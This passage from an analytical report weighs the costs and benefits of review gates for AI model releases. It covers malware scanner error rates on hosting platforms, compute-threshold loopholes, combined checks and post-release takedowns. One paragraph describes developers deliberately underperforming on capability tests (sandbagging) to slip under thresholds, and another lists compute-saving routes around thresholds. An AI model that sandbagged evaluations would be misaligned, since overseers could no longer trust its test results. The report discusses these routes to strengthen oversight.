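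The cost of review, c, depends heavily on how long the review takes. Suppose testing accounts for 0.4 units and a model is useful for a year before a better one replaces it. A 30-day delay then adds 20 × 30/365, or about 1.6 units, which gives the example's c of 2. A 90-day delay would raise c to 5.3 and reduce the gate's value from 11.1 to 7.8. If m were 0.1, the gate would be worthwhile only if the review took less than 13 days.

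A delay can also prevent harm if defenders use the time. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives a formula for the chance that selected defenders put protection in place before the public release and before attackers find a substitute:

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the average number of times a year defenders could finish the job, λ is the average number of times a year attackers could find a substitute, and τ is the delay in years. In Commey's illustrative starting case, defenders need about five months on average and attackers about a year. A two-week delay succeeds about 9% of the time and a 90-day delay about 42%. If defenders need two years and attackers three months, even a one-year delay succeeds only 11% of the time.

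The formula treats protection as a single job. When defenders have many separate software flaws to fix, the percentages are better read as the share of flaws they fix in time.

### Screening two million uploads

A hosting platform has a different problem, because almost all uploads are harmless. Suppose it screens 2,000,000 models, of which 0.1% are harmful. Its scanner catches 80% of the harmful models and wrongly stops 2% of the harmless ones.

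| | Stopped | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Harmless | 39,960 | 1,958,040 | 1,998,000 |

The scanner classifies 98% of models correctly, but only 1 in 26 of the models it blocks is harmful. So few uploads are harmful that even a small error rate on harmless models produces far more false blocks than correct ones.

Real malware figures show the same pattern. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) scanned 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face in spring 2026 and found 41 malicious ones, or 0.04%. The paper describes only two of the 41 as real-world malware, so the rate of serious attacks may be much lower. It found none among 40,000 models from two other platforms. An earlier search it cites found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000, or 0.013%.

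Ali and Case also ran four existing scanners on 10,000 of the models. At least one scanner flagged 565 of them, but only 8 of those turned out to be malicious. Someone checking every flagged model would have examined about 70 harmless models for each malicious one.

*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three of these scanners with its own, which uses a language model to judge whether a suspicious instruction is a normal part of loading a model. The comparison used 959 harmless and 92 malicious models in the pickle format.

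| Scanner | Harmless models flagged | Malicious models missed | Average time per model | Time for 2,000,000 models on one computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.16 seconds | 4 days |
| PickleScan | 28.7% | 0% | 0.21 seconds | 5 days |
| Fickling | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.25 seconds | 6 days |
| DITTO | 0.7% | 0% | 4.2 seconds | 97 days |

The error rates leave out files that a scanner couldn't read, which were about a fifth of the total for ModelScan. DITTO did best, but almost 9% of the test models were malicious, a far higher share than on a real platform. With 8 malicious models in 10,000, a scanner with DITTO's error rates would raise about 70 false alarms while catching those 8.

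Changing the language model inside DITTO also changed its balance of errors. One version flagged only 3 harmless models instead of 7, but missed 24 of the 92 malicious ones. Most users would probably prefer a few extra warnings to missed malicious models, but a platform that deletes every flagged model has more reason to worry about false alarms.

The base rate can be much higher on a specialized site. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, examined 221,304 adapters (LoRAs and similar files) on Civitai. About 15% of them imitated particular people. A scanner for such adapters with the same error rates as in the two-million example would correctly block about 26,600 and wrongly block about 3,800, so nearly nine in ten blocks would be correct. But an adapter that imitates a real person isn't necessarily sexual or abusive, so the share of harmful ones is lower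 and uncertain.

### The cost of keeping up

Ali and Case's scanner, ModelShield, runs each model and monitors its effects on the computer. This takes an average of 17.8 seconds per model, so one computer would need about 412 days to check two million models. A person who spent ten minutes on each would need almost 200 working years.

But a platform has to clear the backlog only once. Hugging Face had 2,669,509 public models on February 28, 2026, according to *Learning From the Best* (2026), and its catalogue listed 3,192,960 in late October, a net increase of about 2,200 a day. One computer running ModelShield can process about 4,900 models a day, not counting download time and very large files, which Ali and Case excluded.

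At the illustrative error rates, a scanner would stop about 46 new models a day, of which only one or two would be harmful. One person could check all 46 in a full working day, spending ten minutes on each. The number of uploads is therefore a poor reason not to review malware alarms. The work would take much longer if reviewers had to judge a model's purpose or test it for dangerous abilities.

### Deciding which models to screen

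A gate is more efficient if it covers fewer models and a larger share of them are harmful. Suppose developers release 1,000 large models, of which 10 are harmful, with m at 0.5 and the other inputs as before. Testing all of them prevents 3,000 units of harm, but false blocks cost 1,980 and reviews cost 2,000, for a net loss of 980. Now suppose a threshold selects 100 models that include 8 of the harmful ones. Testing only those prevents 2,400 units of harm, and false blocks and reviews together cost 384, for a net gain of 2,016, even though two harmful models go untested.

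Thresholds usually depend on training compute or on what the model can do. Compute is convenient because a developer can estimate it before training begins. Capability is closer to what people worry about, but someone has to test the model first to find out whether it needs the full test.

Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that compute thresholds are useful for identifying models that deserve attention but aren't sufficient on their own. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), thresholds work only if advanced models require large, monitored computing clusters and models below the threshold aren't dangerous. Developers could undermine the first condition by spreading training across many small clusters.

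More efficient training methods undermine the second. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates how much training compute a developer could save without making the model less capable.

| Method | What the developer does | Estimated saving in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing a model | Trains a new model with help from an existing one, for example on its answers | Up to about 10 times |
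| Expanding a model | Enlarges a trained model instead of starting again | 20% to 76% |
| Computing more per answer | Lets the finished model work 100 to 1,000 times harder on each question | About 100 times |

A developer who reuses an existing model might need only 5 × 10²⁴ operations to build one that would otherwise take 5 × 10²⁵. The new model would then be at half the European Union's threshold instead of five times the threshold. Using more computation for each answer moves the cost from the developer to the user, which would make large-scale misuse expensive, though an attacker with one valuable target might still pay.

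Pistillo and Villalobos recommend counting fine-tuning toward an American threshold once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1%, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so this rule, like the European Union's one-third rule, would miss most altered models.

A developer can evade a capability threshold by training a model to do badly on the test, or by releasing one that scores just below the threshold and is easy for others to improve. Testers can guard against both by fine-tuning the model themselves. If four of the eight harmful models in the example scored below the threshold and harmless ones took their places above it, the gain would fall from 2,016 to 808, but the gate would still be worthwhile.

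Model size is the wrong screening criterion for some harms. Hawkins and colleagues found that 80% of the "Celebrity" models on Civitai were LoRAs, which are far too small to reach any compute threshold. They link a sharp rise in deepfake models in August 2024 to the release of Flux, an image generator that people could adapt cheaply.

File format is a better criterion for choosing which models to scan for malware. Qin and colleagues found pickle files in 9.3% of popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. If the same share of the two million models used pickle, including all 2,000 harmful ones, scanning only the pickle models would reduce false blocks from 39,960 to about 3,700. The platform would still need to check any programs that come with the weights.

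### Combining checks

Using two tests can reduce either kind of error, depending on how the gatekeeper combines their results. The table uses the frontier example again and assumes that the two tests are equally good and make unrelated mistakes. The gatekeeper runs the second test only if its result could change the decision.

| Rule | Harmful models stopped | Harmless models blocked | Review cost | Net value, m = 0.5 | Net value, m = 0.1 |
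|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 60% | 10% | 2 | 11.1 | −0.9 |
| Block a model that fails either test | 84% | 19% | 3.75 | 13.6 | −3.2 |
| Block only a model that fails both | 36% | 1% | 2.25 | 6.6 | −0.6 |

Blocking a model that fails either test is best when its release would add a lot of danger. When release would add little, blocking only models that fail both tests loses the least of any gate, though having no gate would be better still. In practice, two similar tests tend to miss the same models, so a second test helps most if it works differently from the first.

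Hugging Face combines its malware scanners' results by displaying the most severe label. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that this passed on false alarms about harmless Keras models. The site also labeled two malicious Skops files "Safe" although none of its scanners could read that format. A label such as "not scanned" would have been more accurate.

A platform can save time by running a fast scanner on every model and a slower one only on those the first flags. Suppose the slower scanner confirms 90% of the harmful models among the 41,560 flagged in the two-million-model example and clears 95% of the harmless ones. False blocks would fall from 39,960 to 1,998, but the number of harmful models missed would rise from 400 to 560. At ModelShield's speed, the second check would take less than nine days on one computer, compared with 412 days to scan all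 two million models.

### Removing models after release

A platform that removes a harmful model after release can prevent only part of the harm it could have prevented by acting immediately and permanently. Let e be the share of that harm that the platform can no longer prevent at removal, including later harm from copies people have already downloaded. Let r be the share of the remaining harm that returns when users upload the model again. Removal then prevents (1 − e)(1 − r) of the harm.

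| | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **e = 0.1** | 81% | 45% | 9% |
| **e = 0.5** | 45% | 25% | 5% |
| **e = 0.9** | 9% | 5% | 1% |

Removal therefore achieves little unless the platform acts early and stops users from easily restoring the model. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (2025) used measured delays to simulate the spread of illegal posts. Prompt removal greatly reduced their spread, but current delays often let posts circulate widely before they were removed. Harmful models probably spread more slowly than posts, but people can keep using a model long after its removal.

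Malware can do its damage within hours. In May 2026 someone copied the page of a real OpenAI model on Hugging Face and added a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency from Windows computers. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) reports that the fake reached first place on the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in less than 18 hours. HiddenLayer, a security company, thinks the attackers inflated the download count, since almost all of the 667 accounts that liked the page had names that looked automatically generated.

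Even accurate download counts are a poor measure of e. *The ATOM Report* (2026) notes that a large company may download a model once and use it heavily. Ali and Case found a malicious model that gave an attacker remote control of the user's computer. It was downloaded 108 times in three days, but nobody knows how many of those downloads led to a break-in.

The value of r is also uncertain. Re-uploads after Civitai's 2025 ban on models of real people suggest that r is at least 0.1 for such models, but it could be much higher if users saved the most popular ones first.

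A gate and later removal work well together. If a gate prevents 60% of the harm and removal prevents 25% of the remainder, together they prevent 70%. If removal prevents only 5% of the remainder, the total is 62%.

### Which inputs are known

The inputs are much better known for some harms than for others.

| Input | Malware | Sexual deepfakes | Weapons knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of models that are harmful (p) | Measured, at roughly 0.01% to 0.08% | Partly known, since models of real people are easier to count than abusive ones | A guess |
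| Share caught (s) | Measured on known attacks | Measurable by testing the tools | A guess |
| Share not available elsewhere (m) | High for each victim, though attackers can set other traps | Lower as similar tools spread | Disputed |
| Harm (H) | Partly known, from stolen money and accounts | Serious, but hard to express as a number | A guess about rare disasters |
| False blocks (f) | Measured, but differs greatly between scanners | Depends on the rules for satire and consent | A guess |
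| Harm beyond reach at removal (e) | Can become high within hours | Rises with each download | Near 1 once a capable attacker has a copy |
| Harm restored (r) | Unknown | Probably at least 0.1 | Hardly matters once attackers have copies |

Even the malware figures depend on what counts as malicious. ModelShield missed 37 of the 84 malicious files in a standard set, but 23 of those 37 only did something harmless when they ran, such as printing a message. They were apparently demonstrations of an attack. A platform might reasonably remove them anyway, because someone could replace the harmless code with something worse.

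Comparing a model with its rivals helps estimate m for weapons knowledge, but Zhang warns that such comparisons need an agreed baseline, which is often hard to establish. The estimate also depends on who is looking for the knowledge, because, as Commey points out, withholding a model delays only people who can't get a similar one elsewhere. A well-funded criminal group might steal or buy access to a similar model, while a small hospital trying to defend its computers might have to wait.

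Commey tried to allow for this uncertainty by comparing four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions.

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it did best |
|---|---|
| Open release with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Early access for defenders, then open release | 31.3% |
| Controlled access only | 18.3% |
| Open release with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

These percentages depend on the range of assumptions, so they aren't the chances that each policy is right. Controlled access did best in 7.7% of combinations when Commey narrowed that range and in 32.3% when Commey widened it. Commey also lists six inputs that nobody has measured, including how long attackers and defenders need to find substitutes and how often safety filters block legitimate defensive work.

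### What the calculation leaves out

The formula counts a refusal the same way whoever makes it, but a gatekeeper may have its own reasons to refuse, such as protecting sales of a closed model. Commey's model doesn't separately measure the risks of political interference, censorship or discrimination by whoever controls access. Adding them to c would require putting a number on a government's power to stop publications it dislikes, and there is no good way to do that.

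Averages also don't show who is harmed. Blocking a model could count as 20 units whether it inconveniences a large company or leaves a rural clinic without a usable medical assistant. The company can probably buy a substitute, but the clinic may not be able to.

False blocks can be spread just as unequally among developers. Suppose the gatekeeper knows five out of seven developers, and wrongly blocks 2% of their harmless models but 30% of everyone else's. The overall rate is still 10%, as in the frontier example, so the formula gives the same result as it would for a gate that treats all developers alike. Publishing the rate for each group would expose the difference, provided someone independent checked whether the blocked models were harmful.
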